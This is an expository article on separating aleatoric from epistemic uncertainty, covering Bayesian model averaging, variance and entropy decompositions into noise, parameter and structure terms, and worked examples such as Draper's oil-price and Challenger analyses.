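# Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and when averaging over model structures captures the epistemic part

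## What are data noise, model uncertainty and model structure?

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. The outcome may vary even when all the model's inputs stay the same, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty, or noise. The forecaster may also not know which model describes the process, which is epistemic uncertainty. Either one widens the forecast, so its width alone does not show the cause. One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is Bayesian model averaging, which weights each of several models by its probability given the data and uses the differences among their predictions as the estimate.

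Suppose a grower has to forecast next year's wheat yield on two plots. The dry plot has forty years of records, with an average yield of 8 tonnes per hectare and a standard deviation of 1 tonne due to rainfall. The irrigated plot gives almost the same yield every year, but nobody has grown this variety there, and trials on similar soils suggest a steady level of 8 tonnes, give or take 1. Both forecasts are 8 ± 1. Another season of records will hardly narrow the forecast for the dry plot, while a single harvest will remove most of the uncertainty about the irrigated one. So a trial or a year's delay is worth paying for only on the irrigated plot.

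The risk of going ahead differs too. Over a 25-year lease, the good and bad years on the dry plot largely cancel, and if the years are independent, the standard deviation of the average yield falls to 0.2 tonnes. On the irrigated plot, a wrong guess about the yield level affects every harvest, so the 25-year average stays about as uncertain as a single year's yield. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) warned engineers that a shared unknown makes random events depend on one another, and that an analyst who treats it as noise can miss the dependence.

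Someone who must bet now on a single outcome can ignore the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, part of a review of guidance on earthquake hazard, illustrates this with a coin flip. The uncertainty is aleatoric before the flip and epistemic afterward, while the coin is still covered, but a rational person's bet should be the same in both cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, agree that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant when a decision is forced, but note that a classifier can often decline to answer and a learning algorithm can often choose which data to collect next. *Treatment of Uncertainty* also describes a case where the distinction matters. If a later study raises the estimated hazard at a site above a regulatory limit, the owner faces a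 costly retrofit, whereas a lower estimate brings only a modest gain. An owner who expects the estimate to change therefore has a reason to build more strongly today.

### Where the two terms come from

"Epistemic" comes from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, and "aleatory" from the Latin *alea*, a dice game (Fowlie, 2026, *It's all in your head*). Engineers used both terms long before machine-learning researchers did. The hazard guidance that the National Academies panel reviewed defined epistemic uncertainty as the part due to incomplete knowledge of a phenomenon, and aleatory uncertainty as the part inherent in a random phenomenon. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition depends on the modeller. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not.

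In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty overlap. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) give the example of wind load on a building in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from a limited record, so their description of the randomness is also uncertain. They find that engineers still mix the two kinds in their calculations.

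Kendall and Gal (2017) applied the distinction to deep learning in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, citing the engineers' 2009 paper. They trained networks to estimate the distance to every point in a photograph, and estimated both kinds of uncertainty in the predictions. When the training set grew from a quarter of the images to all of them, the average epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance changed little, from 0.506 to 0.485. This pattern fits the definitions, although the epistemic figures come from an approximate method, Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with random units of the network switched off.

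Hüllermeier and Waegeman's standard survey compares guessing whether a coin will land heads or tails with guessing whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person may give each answer a probability of one half in both cases, but only the doubt about the word can be removed, by looking it up in a dictionary. Machine learning researchers therefore usually use "epistemic" as shorthand for reducible uncertainty and "aleatoric" for irreducible uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, keep that usage but call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs.

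Physicists' older distinction between "statistical" and "systematic" uncertainty is not the same as the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) treats it as a separate axis that concerns where an uncertainty comes from. Epistemic uncertainty is statistical when it comes from too little data and systematic when it comes from a faulty theory.

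For a numerical outcome, variance can measure both data noise and epistemic uncertainty. The predictive variance is the variance of a future outcome given the input and the data seen so far, with every unknown feature of the model averaged out. It is the sum of a noise term and an epistemic term. The noise term is the average, over plausible models, of the outcome variance each model predicts. The epistemic term is the variance, over the same models, of the mean outcome each model predicts.

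### Structure and parameters

"Model uncertainty" is ambiguous. Kendall and Gal use it for doubt about the numerical weights inside one network. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reserve it for doubt about the whole family of models, and call doubt about the best member of a given family "approximation uncertainty". Draper (1995) uses clearer terms in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, where he writes a model as a pair, M = (S, θ). S is the structure, the assumptions that fix the model's form. θ is the parameters, numbers whose meaning depends on that form. For example, "yield rises in a straight line with rainfall" is a structure, and the line's slope and intercept are its parameters.

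Structures come in many kinds, and three of them recur in the literature on model averaging:

- **A set of regression variables.** Each subset of the available predictors is one structure, and its coefficients are the parameters. With p predictors there are 2ᵖ subsets, as Clyde and George (2004), in *Model Uncertainty*, note, which for 20 predictors is already more than a million.
- **A causal graph.** Arrows run from causes to effects, and the parameters describe how strongly each effect responds. Three variables allow 25 different graphs without loops.
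- **A network architecture.** The number of layers, their widths and the connections between them make up the structure, and the connection weights are the parameters. Much deep-learning work fixes the architecture and averages over the weights alone, so "model averaging" there often means averaging inside a single structure.

Draper complained that analysts routinely admit doubt about θ but ignore doubt about S. They search the data for the best structure, then proceed as if they had known it from the start. He cites a simulation study by Adams of 114 ways to build a regression, run on data in which the outcome had no relation to any predictor. A valid test of the fitted regressions should have given an average p-value of 0.5. Every strategy that used a standard automatic method to select variables gave an average below 0.01, which an analyst would normally take as strong evidence of a relationship.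 Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) warn in *Bayesian model averaging* that ignoring doubt about S leads to "decisions that are more risky than one thinks they are".

### Averaging over structures

The Bayesian remedy treats the structure as one more unknown. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over structures and parameters that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability that a given structure with given parameters assigns to the data D. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the result so that it sums to one:

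p(S, θ | D) ∝ p(S) · p(θ | S) · p(D | θ, S)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over structures and parameters given the data. Averaging the forecasts of all models over the posterior gives the predictive distribution, which is the probability of each value of a future outcome y at an input x.

A predictive distribution alone does not separate noise from ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally probable. The predictive probability of heads is one half for both, because averaging over the possible biases removes the difference. The difference is visible only before averaging, in how much the individual models' predictions vary.

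For a list of candidate structures S₁, …, S_K, the predictive distribution takes the form that statisticians call Bayesian model averaging:

p(y | x, D) = Σₖ p(Sₖ | D) · p(y | x, Sₖ, D)

Each structure makes its own forecast, having already averaged over its own parameters, and the forecast counts in proportion to the structure's posterior probability. Clyde and George give that weight as

p(Sₖ | D) = p(D | Sₖ) · p(Sₖ) / Σⱼ p(D | Sⱼ) · p(Sⱼ)

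where p(D | Sₖ) = ∫ p(D | θ, Sₖ) · p(θ | Sₖ) dθ is the marginal likelihood. The ratio of two marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor, the amount by which the data shift the odds between two structures.

The integral keeps the most flexible structure from always scoring highest. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, describe the marginal likelihood as the probability of generating the data set after drawing the parameters at random from the prior. A straight line through the origin and a polynomial of 100 terms can both fit data that lie along a line. But the polynomial can also generate an enormous range of other data sets, and because its probabilities must sum to one, it can assign only a little probability to the observed data.

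If the data constrain a parameter well, the marginal likelihood is approximately the best-fit likelihood times a penalty called the Occam factor, which is the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. Suppose an extra parameter has a prior 10 units wide and the data narrow it to 0.5. Its Occam factor is 1/20, so adding the parameter must raise the best-fit likelihood more than twentyfold before the larger structure gains weight. If the prior were 100 units wide, the same data would have to give more than a two-hundredfold increase.

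Fowlie considers a falling object whose height follows either a quadratic or a cubic law in time. Four measurements favour the quadratic law by a factor of about 120. Most of that comes from the third measurement, which contributes a factor of about 18. The first two measurements roughly fix the quadratic law's two parameters, so it predicts the third precisely and correctly, while the cubic law, with three parameters, still allows almost any value. If the two laws start with equal prior probability, the quadratic ends with a weight of about 0.992. However, this result depends on the prior for the cubic coefficient. Fowlie let the coefficient range over about 50 m/s³ either side of zero; with a prior much narrower than 1 m/s³, the same measurements hardly distinguish the two laws. Posterior weights therefore depend on the analyst's assumptions about parameters as well as on the evidence,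 and a deliberately vague prior is not neutral, because it heavily penalises the structure that has it.

A high weight also doesn't guarantee good forecasts. A structure with a vague prior may predict the first few data points badly, learn quickly, and forecast very well afterwards. Its marginal likelihood will still be low, because the low probabilities it gave those first points remain in the product. Lotfi and colleagues show that among neural network architectures, the marginal likelihood can be negatively correlated with accuracy on new data. They consider it a sound measure of whether a prior model generated the data, but a poor guide to which trained model will predict best.

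In model averaging, the choice of candidate models matters as much as their weights. Draper argues that nobody can average over every possible model. Even a sequence of ten yes-or-no observations admits a space of models with more than 1,000 dimensions, far too many to estimate from ten data points, so the analyst has to rule out most of that space in advance. His main illustration is a 1980 forecasting exercise in which a 43-person working group ran ten econometric models of the oil price under twelve scenarios. An equal-weight average of the ten models under the group's central scenario put the 1986 price at about $39 a barrel, with 90% limits of roughly $27 and $51. The actual price was about $13. The interval included the differences among the ten models but left out the error around each model's forecast and the other eleven scenarios, one of which was fairly close to what happened.

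### A case with three structures

In this example with invented numbers, an analyst fits three rival structures, A, B and C, to the same data and uses them to predict one new outcome at one input.

| Structure | Posterior weight | Predicted mean | Variance of that mean from uncertain parameters | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 4 |
| B | 0.3 | 12 | 0.4 | 4 |
| C | 0.2 | 15 | 0.6 | 4 |

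The weights are the posterior probabilities p(Sₖ | D). If the three structures started out equally probable, the data are 2.5 times as probable under A as under C, which is weak evidence compared with the factor of 120 for the falling object. The parameter variances measure the uncertainty that would remain if the analyst knew the structure. If A were certainly right, its predicted mean of 10 would still have a standard deviation of about 0.7. The noise variance of 4 means that outcomes scatter around the true mean with a standard deviation of 2, whichever structure is right. An analyst who kept only A, the most probable structure, would forecast 10 and discard the other two, which together have half of the posterior probability and both predict a higher value.

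## How does predictive variance split into noise, parameter and structure terms?

The law of total variance, a rule of elementary probability, separates the noise term from the epistemic term. Let Y be a future outcome and Z anything unknown that bears on it, such as which model is right. For each value of Z, let m(Z) be the mean of Y and v(Z) its variance. A variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, so for a given Z the mean of Y² is v(Z) + m(Z)². Averaging over Z gives

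E[Y²] = E[v(Z)] + E[m(Z)²]

The overall mean of Y is E[m(Z)]. Subtracting its square from both sides turns the left side into the variance of Y and the last term into the variance of m(Z):

Var(Y) = E[v(Z)] + Var(m(Z))

The derivation needs finite variances but no normal distribution. In a forecast, Z is the whole model, structure S and parameters θ together, and all the averages run over the posterior:

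Var(y | x, D) = E[Var(y | x, S, θ)] + Var(E[y | x, S, θ])

The average on the right is the noise term, and the variance of the predicted means is the epistemic term. This form assumes that past data add no information about the new outcome once the model is known, which holds when observations are independent given the model.

Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance*, work through a simple case with one structure. Outcomes are normal with known variance σ², and the prior for their unknown mean has variance τ². After n observations the predictive variance is

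σ² + 1 / (n/σ² + 1/τ²)

With a vague prior, the epistemic term is close to σ²/n. For the dry wheat plot, with a standard deviation of 1 tonne and forty years of records, the noise term is 1 and the epistemic term is about 0.025. For the irrigated plot, the noise term is close to 0 and the epistemic term is 1. The total variances are almost the same, at about 1.025 and 1.

### Separating parameters from structure

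A second use of the law divides the epistemic term. Across structures, with the parameters already averaged out, the law gives

Var(y | x, D) = E_S[Var(y | x, S, D)] + Var_S(E[y | x, S, D])

Inside any one structure only the parameters are unknown, so the law applies again to the variance in the square brackets:

Var(y | x, S, D) = E_θ[Var(y | x, S, θ)] + Var_θ(E[y | x, S, θ])

Putting this into the line above produces three terms:

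Var(y | x, D) = E_S E_θ[Var(y | x, S, θ)] + E_S Var_θ(E[y | x, S, θ]) + Var_S(E[y | x, S, D])

The three terms are, in order, the noise term, the within-structure variance and the between-structure variance. The last two add up to the epistemic term.

Structures A, B and C predict means of 10, 12 and 15, which have a weighted average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.2 × 15 = 11.6. Each structure contributes its noise variance, its parameter variance and the squared distance of its mean from 11.6, each multiplied by the structure's weight.

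| Structure | Weight | Noise | Within-structure | Distance from 11.6 | Between-structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.25 | −1.6 | 1.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 3.4 | 2.31 |
| Sum | 1 | 4.00 | 0.49 | | 3.64 |

The predictive variance is 4 (noise) + 0.49 (parameters) + 3.64 (structure) = 8.13, a standard deviation of about 2.85. Uncertainty about the structure accounts for 45% of the variance and uncertainty about the parameters for only 6%, so better parameter estimates within each structure would hardly narrow the forecast. Evidence that distinguished between the three structures could nearly halve the variance.

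An analyst who kept only structure A would report a variance of 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 around a mean of 10. If each structure's forecast is normal, the 95% interval from A alone runs from 5.8 to 14.2. Under the full average, the outcome has about a 20% chance of falling outside that interval, compared with the 5% the analyst would report.

Structure C has only a fifth of the weight but contributes almost two thirds of the between-structure variance, because its mean lies far from the others and the formula squares the distance. If the analyst dropped C for being the least probable and rescaled the other two weights, the total would fall from 8.13 to 5.40. An improbable structure can therefore strongly affect the epistemic term, which is a problem for methods that estimate the term from a limited sample of structures.

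The split also doesn't show uncertainty about the noise level, because the epistemic term measures only uncertainty about the mean outcome and the noise term is an average across structures. Suppose the three structures had noise variances of 2, 4 and 9 instead of 4 each. The weighted average would still be 4, and all three terms would stay the same, even though the structures now differ widely in how noisy they predict the outcome to be.

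### A common misreading of the model-averaging formula

The variance formula that Hoeting and colleagues gave in their tutorial has two terms, and it is tempting to read them as noise and epistemic uncertainty. With wₖ for the posterior weight of structure Sₖ, μₖ for its predicted mean and μ̄ for the weighted average of the means, it is

Var(y | x, D) = Σₖ wₖ · Var(y | x, Sₖ, D) + Σₖ wₖ · (μₖ − μ̄)²

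The variance Var(y | x, Sₖ, D) is conditioned on the structure but not on the parameters, so it contains parameter uncertainty as well as noise. In the running example, the weighted average of these variances is 4.49, of which 4 is noise and 0.49 comes from the parameters. *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance* (Dustin and Clarke, 2024) writes out both ways of conditioning for a model average. In the example, conditioning on structure alone gives 4.49 + 3.64, while conditioning on both structure and parameters gives 4 + 4.13. Only the second split separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

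The mistake is small here because the parameters are well determined. If the parameter variances were ten times as large, the weighted average would be 8.9, and more than half of what the analyst took for irreducible noise would be uncertainty about the parameters. Inconsistent terminology makes the mistake more likely, since Draper uses "within-structure variance" for the whole weighted average, including noise, while the three-term formula above uses it for the parameter term alone.

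The average predictive variance within a method can be much larger than the noise variance. *Testing for the Important Components of Posterior Predictive Variance* (Dustin and Clarke, 2022) reports a simulation with 50 observations from a linear regression with 100 candidate predictors, only five of which had any effect. Dustin and Clarke fitted the data with five methods that shrink regression coefficients towards zero. They weighted the methods by stacking, which, unlike posterior weighting, chooses the weights that best predict held-out data. The predictive variance for a new observation was 2.97, of which 2.39 was the average variance within a method and 0.58 came from differences between methods. The true noise variance was 1, so anyone who read 2.39 as noise would overestimate it by a factor of more than two. Most of the excess came from the elastic net, which had a quarter of the weight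 and a predictive variance of 6.73, while the lasso had three quarters of the weight and a variance of 1.02.

### The order of conditioning

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the predictive variance as a conserved quantity. The model and the data determine the total, and the analyst chooses only how to divide it. With two unknowns, the analyst can condition on either one first. The noise term averages over both unknowns at once, so it is the same in either order, but the other two terms may change.

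Their main illustration is the normal-gamma model, a standard model for normal outcomes whose mean μ and precision λ (the reciprocal of the noise variance) are both unknown. The prior for λ is a gamma distribution. For a given λ, the prior for μ is normal, with a variance proportional to the noise variance. The posterior has the same form. Write α and β for the shape and rate of its gamma distribution, and κ for the number of observations plus the weight of the prior, counted in observations. The noise term is then

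β / (α − 1)

and the epistemic term is

β / (κ(α − 1))

If α = 11, β = 40 and κ = 20, these come to 4 and 0.2.

Suppose the analyst conditions on the precision first and the mean second. In this model every value of λ gives the same posterior estimate of μ, so the variance across precisions is 0 and the variance due to μ, for a given precision, is 0.2. If the analyst starts with the mean instead, the variance across means is 0.2 and the remaining variance due to λ is 0. Changing the order moves the 0.2 from the middle term of the formula to the last. It is due to the unknown mean in both cases, so the only harm is that analysts who compare terms by position may confuse each other.

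Chaudhuri and colleagues also consider a prior for μ whose variance does not depend on the precision λ, and this small change has a more serious effect. When the noise is low, the data are informative and the estimate of μ stays near their average, but when the noise is high, the estimate moves towards the prior mean. The predicted outcome therefore depends on the precision, and an analyst who conditions on λ first attributes part of the epistemic term to it. An analyst who conditions on μ first attributes none of the term to the precision, because once μ is known the precision has no effect on the mean outcome. Both calculations are correct, so which unknown appears to matter depends on the order of conditioning.

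The order of conditioning can even reverse which unknown gets the larger share of the variance. Suppose there are two equally probable models of the oil price and two equally probable scenarios. In a calm market both models predict $30. In a supply crisis one still predicts $30 and the other predicts $70. The variance of the four predictions is 300. Conditioning on the scenario first assigns 100 to the scenarios and 200 to the models, whereas conditioning on the model first assigns 100 to the models and 200 to the scenarios. The variance arises because one model predicts a different price in one scenario, and the formula assigns this combined effect to whichever unknown comes second.

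The order is easier to choose for structures and parameters. Structure comes first because a parameter such as a slope has a meaning only inside a structure. Chaudhuri and colleagues call the reverse order well defined mathematically but "statistically inappropriate" for model averaging. No such rule helps when neither of two structural choices is nested in the other, such as which predictors to include and which curve to fit. An analyst who reports each choice's share of the variance should also state the order used, or report the shares under both orders.

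The noise term depends on which unknowns the analyst conditions on, but not on the order. Chaudhuri and colleagues give an example with counts that fits a shop where the number of daily visitors follows a Poisson distribution with mean 100 and each visitor buys something with probability 0.3. The variance of daily sales is then 30. A forecaster who conditions only on the average number of visitors treats all 30 as noise. One who also conditions on the day's actual number of visitors treats only 21 as noise, and the other 9 is uncertainty that counting the visitors would remove.

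### The oil price, as seen from 1980

Draper calculated an early three-term split of predictive variance for a real forecast, the 1986 oil price. The calculation included all twelve scenarios and the error around each model's forecast. He weighted the ten econometric models equally and gave the central "reference" scenario a probability of 0.32. Each other scenario got 0.08 or 0.04, depending on how many unusual conditions it required.

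| Source of uncertainty | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between scenarios | 354 | 40% |
| Differences between models within a scenario | 363 | 40% |
| Error around each model's forecast | 178 | 20% |
| Total | 895 | 100% |

The mean forecast was about $46, with a standard deviation of about $30. Under the reference scenario alone, the models' predictions had a standard deviation of $8, so the fuller analysis gave a variance about fourteen times as large (roughly 900 versus 64). Draper argued that governments and companies would have hedged much more if they had seen this analysis, and that all the necessary information was available in 1980.

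The components depend heavily on Draper's judgement. The working group had not assessed forecast error, so he assumed that its standard deviation was a quarter of each forecast. If he had assumed a tenth, the forecast-error term would have been about 28 instead of 178. That term also combines noise with parameter uncertainty, because he could not separate them. The scenario probabilities were judgements too, although he reports that other plausible choices led to similar conclusions. He got the nearly equal figures for scenarios and models by conditioning on the scenario first.

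The extra variance also came largely from forecasts of high prices, whereas the actual price was low, at about $13. By Draper's figures, one scenario, in which demand responded weakly to price and OPEC production fell sharply, had an average forecast of $121. Its probability was only 0.04, but it contributed about 63% of the variance between scenarios and half of the variance between models. Draper's predictive distribution had its 1% point at $14 and its 95% point at $92, so the actual price still fell in the extreme lower tail. He noted that $13 was "by no means out of the question", with a probability density about one eighteenth of the peak. That is fair in comparison with the earlier band of $27 to $51, but variance measures spread without direction, so a large epistemic term does not guarantee that the forecast is wide on the side where the outcome will fall.

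### Outcomes that are categories

Draper's other main example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed. The forecast temperature at launch was 31°F, and no earlier shuttle had launched below 53°F. Draper averaged six structures that relate temperature, and in one case a test pressure, to the probability that the seal in a given joint would erode. Five of them fitted the earlier flights well but gave different probabilities at 31°F. The sixth, in which temperature had no effect, had a posterior weight of 0.005. The average probability was 0.88, and its variance was 0.0473, of which 0.0338 came from parameters within a structure and 0.0135 from differences between structures. This total was more than twice the variance of the simple logistic model that earlier analysts had used.

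These figures contain no noise because the unknown quantity is a probability, not an outcome. Noise enters when we forecast whether a particular seal will erode. If we code erosion as 1 and no erosion as 0, an outcome with erosion probability p has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The mean probability is 0.88, so the predictive variance is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.106. Subtracting the epistemic variance of 0.047 leaves a noise term of 0.058. Almost half the predictive variance therefore came from not knowing the true probability.

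Coding works for two categories. With three or more, such as the possible diagnoses for a scan, the labels have no meaningful average, and machine-learning researchers usually measure uncertainty by entropy instead. For category probabilities p₁, …, p_K, the entropy is

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ · log₂ pₖ

It is 0 bits when one category is certain and highest when all are equally probable. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Let p be the vector of probabilities that one model predicts and p̄ its average over the posterior. Then

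H(p̄) = E[H(p)] + I(y; S, θ)

The left side is the total uncertainty, and the average entropy E[H(p)] is the noise term. The remainder, I(y; S, θ), is the epistemic term. It is the mutual information between the outcome and the model, which measures how many bits of uncertainty about the outcome would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned which model was right. Like the epistemic variance, it splits into a structure part and a parameter part, I(y; S) + I(y; θ | S).

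If two equally weighted structures give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for "yes", the averaged probability is 0.5 and the total entropy is 1 bit. Each structure has an entropy of 0.469 bits, which is the noise term, and the remaining 0.531 bits are the epistemic term. The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Its noise term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and its epistemic term is 0.4² = 0.16, since each structure's probability lies 0.4 from the average. The epistemic share is therefore 53% of the entropy but 64% of the variance, so such a percentage is hard to interpret unless the measure is stated.

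Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, extend the variance split to any number of categories. They treat each category k as a separate yes-or-no question. If Θₖ is the uncertain probability of category k and Yₖ is 1 when that category occurs, the law of total variance gives

Var(Yₖ) = E[Θₖ(1 − Θₖ)] + Var(Θₖ)

Summing over the categories gives an overall figure. With two categories, both have the same figure, so the sum is double either one and the example above becomes 0.5 = 0.18 + 0.32. The separate figures are useful when mistakes about one category are more serious than mistakes about another. For a scan of a patient with tumours, an ensemble of networks had little epistemic uncertainty about melanoma but a lot about lung cancer and lymphoma, so a doctor could label more examples of those two diseases only. *Second-Order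 Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes a badly written digit for which the networks gave consistent probabilities for a 4 but not for a 2 or a 6, which suggests collecting more images of 2s and 6s.

### The dispute over mutual information

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, doubt that mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty. They found that the entropy split often behaved implausibly on image data, but their main argument is axiomatic, listing properties that a good measure should have and looking for violations. The epistemic term should be largest when the forecaster considers every possible probability equally plausible. It should grow when the forecaster's belief spreads out around the same average, and stay the same when the belief moves along the probability scale without changing shape.

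Beliefs about a coin's probability of heads show what is at stake. The table gives both splits for four such beliefs.

| Belief about the probability of heads | Entropy: noise + epistemic (bits) | Variance: noise + epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Either 0 or 1, equally plausible | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0.25 |
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally plausible | 0.72 + 0.28 | 0.167 + 0.083 |
| Either 0.4 or 0.6, equally plausible | 0.971 + 0.029 | 0.24 + 0.01 |
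| Either 0.8 or 1, equally plausible | 0.361 + 0.108 | 0.08 + 0.01 |

Statisticians often represent complete ignorance about a coin's probability of heads with a uniform belief, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Measured by mutual information, the epistemic uncertainty of this belief is only 0.28 bits. It reaches the maximum of 1 bit for a forecaster who knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails and considers both equally likely, even though this forecaster has narrowed the possibilities to two. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information is "more a measure of divergence or conflict than of ignorance".

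That description is accurate, but the behavior it describes is a defect only if the epistemic term is meant to measure ignorance about the coin. The ranking is right if the term is meant to measure how much knowing the coin would improve a forecast of the next toss. Learning whether a coin has two heads or two tails makes the toss perfectly predictable, whereas learning the bias of an ordinary coin usually leaves most of the uncertainty.

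The objection about location is mathematically correct. The beliefs "0.4 or 0.6" and "0.8 or 1" have the same shape, but the mutual information is almost four times as large for the second. Wimmer and colleagues' own example is weaker. They report 0.04 and 0.08 bits for uniform beliefs over 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.45 to 0.85, but direct calculation gives 0.039 and 0.043. There is also a case for the dependence on location, because models near the end of the scale differ more in what they imply about the data. A single tail rules out a probability of 1 for heads but hardly distinguishes 0.4 from 0.6.

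Contrary to their claim, mutual information rises when a belief spreads out around a fixed average. Entropy is a concave function, so spreading the belief lowers the average entropy of the individual models. Total entropy depends only on the averaged probability and does not change, so the difference between the two, which is the mutual information, increases. Their counterexample moves from "0.45 or 0.95" to the uniform belief, but this changes the average probability from 0.7 to 0.5, which breaks the condition that the average stay fixed. Mutual information also rises in that example, from 0.24 to 0.28 bits. Sale and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the earlier paper, prove that entropy computed label by label has this property in its strict form.

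Their defence of variance answers some of the objections. Var(Θₖ) is the same wherever the belief lies on the scale, as the 0.01 in both of the last two rows shows. But the uniform belief still does not have the largest epistemic term. Its term is 0.083, compared with 0.25 for the coin with two heads or two tails, and their theorem gives it the maximum only for total uncertainty. They point out that statisticians and decision theorists dispute whether the uniform belief should count as the most uncertain one. Wimmer and colleagues criticised total entropy for depending only on the averaged probability and not on how widely the belief is spread around it, and the same is true of total variance.

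Later work has sometimes claimed more for the variance split than the theorem supports. The split can fail to reach a maximum under complete ignorance, but *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) adopts it for language models, claiming that it avoids the axiomatic violations, including this one. The derivation of the law of total variance does not require the prediction of the single best-fitting model to equal the posterior average, though the paper states that both splits do. The paper's shortcut does require this, because it computes both terms from one trained network.

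A deeper objection is to adding the terms at all, and it applies to variance as much as to entropy. Wimmer and colleagues consider a learner with no data, whose total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two share a scale and the noise term is the difference between them, the noise term must be zero, even though the process may be noisy. They suggest that subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty gives at best a lower bound on the true noise, and that a single probability distribution may not be able to represent complete ignorance.

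Sale and colleagues use prediction error to justify adding the two terms. Suppose a forecaster states a probability and receives a penalty equal to its squared distance from the outcome. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the best forecast without knowing the right structure is 0.5, with an expected penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who knew the structure would state 0.9 or 0.1, with an expected penalty of 0.09. The difference of 0.16 is the epistemic term. A logarithmic penalty gives the entropy figures in the same way. On this reading the two terms must add up to the total, because the epistemic term is defined as the amount by which knowing the model would reduce the expected penalty.

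That definition makes the noise term an expectation under the forecaster's current beliefs, so it may be far from the true noise. Someone with a uniform belief about a coin's bias expects 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the next toss to remain even after learning the bias, but if the coin has two heads, the true figure is zero.

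## Does more data always shrink the epistemic term?

Kendall and Gal described epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data", and many later papers use that as the definition. The variance formula defines the epistemic term without reference to future data. Whether the two definitions agree depends on where the new data come from.

More data shrinks the epistemic term in the simplest case, a normal mean with known noise variance σ², where the term is about σ²/n after n observations. On the dry wheat plot, it falls from 0.1 after ten years of records to 0.006 after 160, while the noise term stays at 1.

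The law of total variance shows when to expect such a fall. Let m be the mean outcome at the input of interest, which is uncertain because it depends on the model, and let D′ be data that the forecaster has not yet collected. Then

Var(m | D) = E[Var(m | D, D′)] + Var(E[m | D, D′])

The left side is the current epistemic term, and the first term on the right is its expected value after the new data arrive. The expected fall is therefore the last term, which measures how much the new data could move the mean forecast. If no possible result would change the mean forecast, the epistemic term will not fall on average.

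More data shrinks the epistemic term on average, but a particular result can raise it. Suppose a new observation is twice as probable under structure C as under A or B, and hardly changes the three structures' predicted means. The weights move from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.42, 0.25 and 0.33, and the between-structure variance rises from 3.64 to 4.64, so the analyst is less sure of the outcome despite having more evidence.

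### A hidden bit that the training data never reveal

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a problem in which the epistemic term never falls, however large the training set. The input X is either 0 or 1, and a hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At X = 0, every label is a fair coin flip independent of J. At X = 1, the label always equals J. All the training examples have X = 0, but the forecaster must predict a label at X = 1.

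A million training labels are coin flips, equally probable whether J is 0 or 1, so the forecaster still gives each value of J a probability of one half. The total uncertainty about the label at X = 1 is log 2 nats, or 1 bit. Anyone who knew J could predict that label with certainty, so the noise term is zero and the whole bit is epistemic. Measured as variance, the noise term is 0 and the epistemic term is 0.25. A single label at X = 1 would reveal J and reduce the epistemic term to zero. Like the million training labels, more records from the dry wheat plot would do little to reduce uncertainty about the irrigated one.

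Young draws two theorems from this example. Under the non-partition theorem, the epistemic term equals log 2 (one bit) at every sample size, the noise term is zero, and one observation from elsewhere removes all the uncertainty. Some uncertainty is therefore neither aleatoric nor reducible by more training data. Under the inconsistency theorem, no classification can satisfy two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty at once, as the mutual information between the outcome and the model and as the part that vanishes with more training data. In the example, the whole bit is epistemic by the first definition but not by the second, so a two-way split using the second would have to class it as aleatoric, even though the noise term is zero.

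Young's remedy is to state which data the forecaster could collect, and to divide uncertainty into three parts:

- **Aleatoric uncertainty** remains even when the forecaster knows the right model.
- **Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty** disappears with enough further data from the training source.
- **Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty** disappears only with data from a different source, such as new inputs or an experiment.

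The three parts add up to the total only if some permitted plan would reveal the right model. A forecaster who could never observe a label at X = 1 would keep the whole bit of uncertainty, which would be epistemic even though no permitted plan could reduce it.

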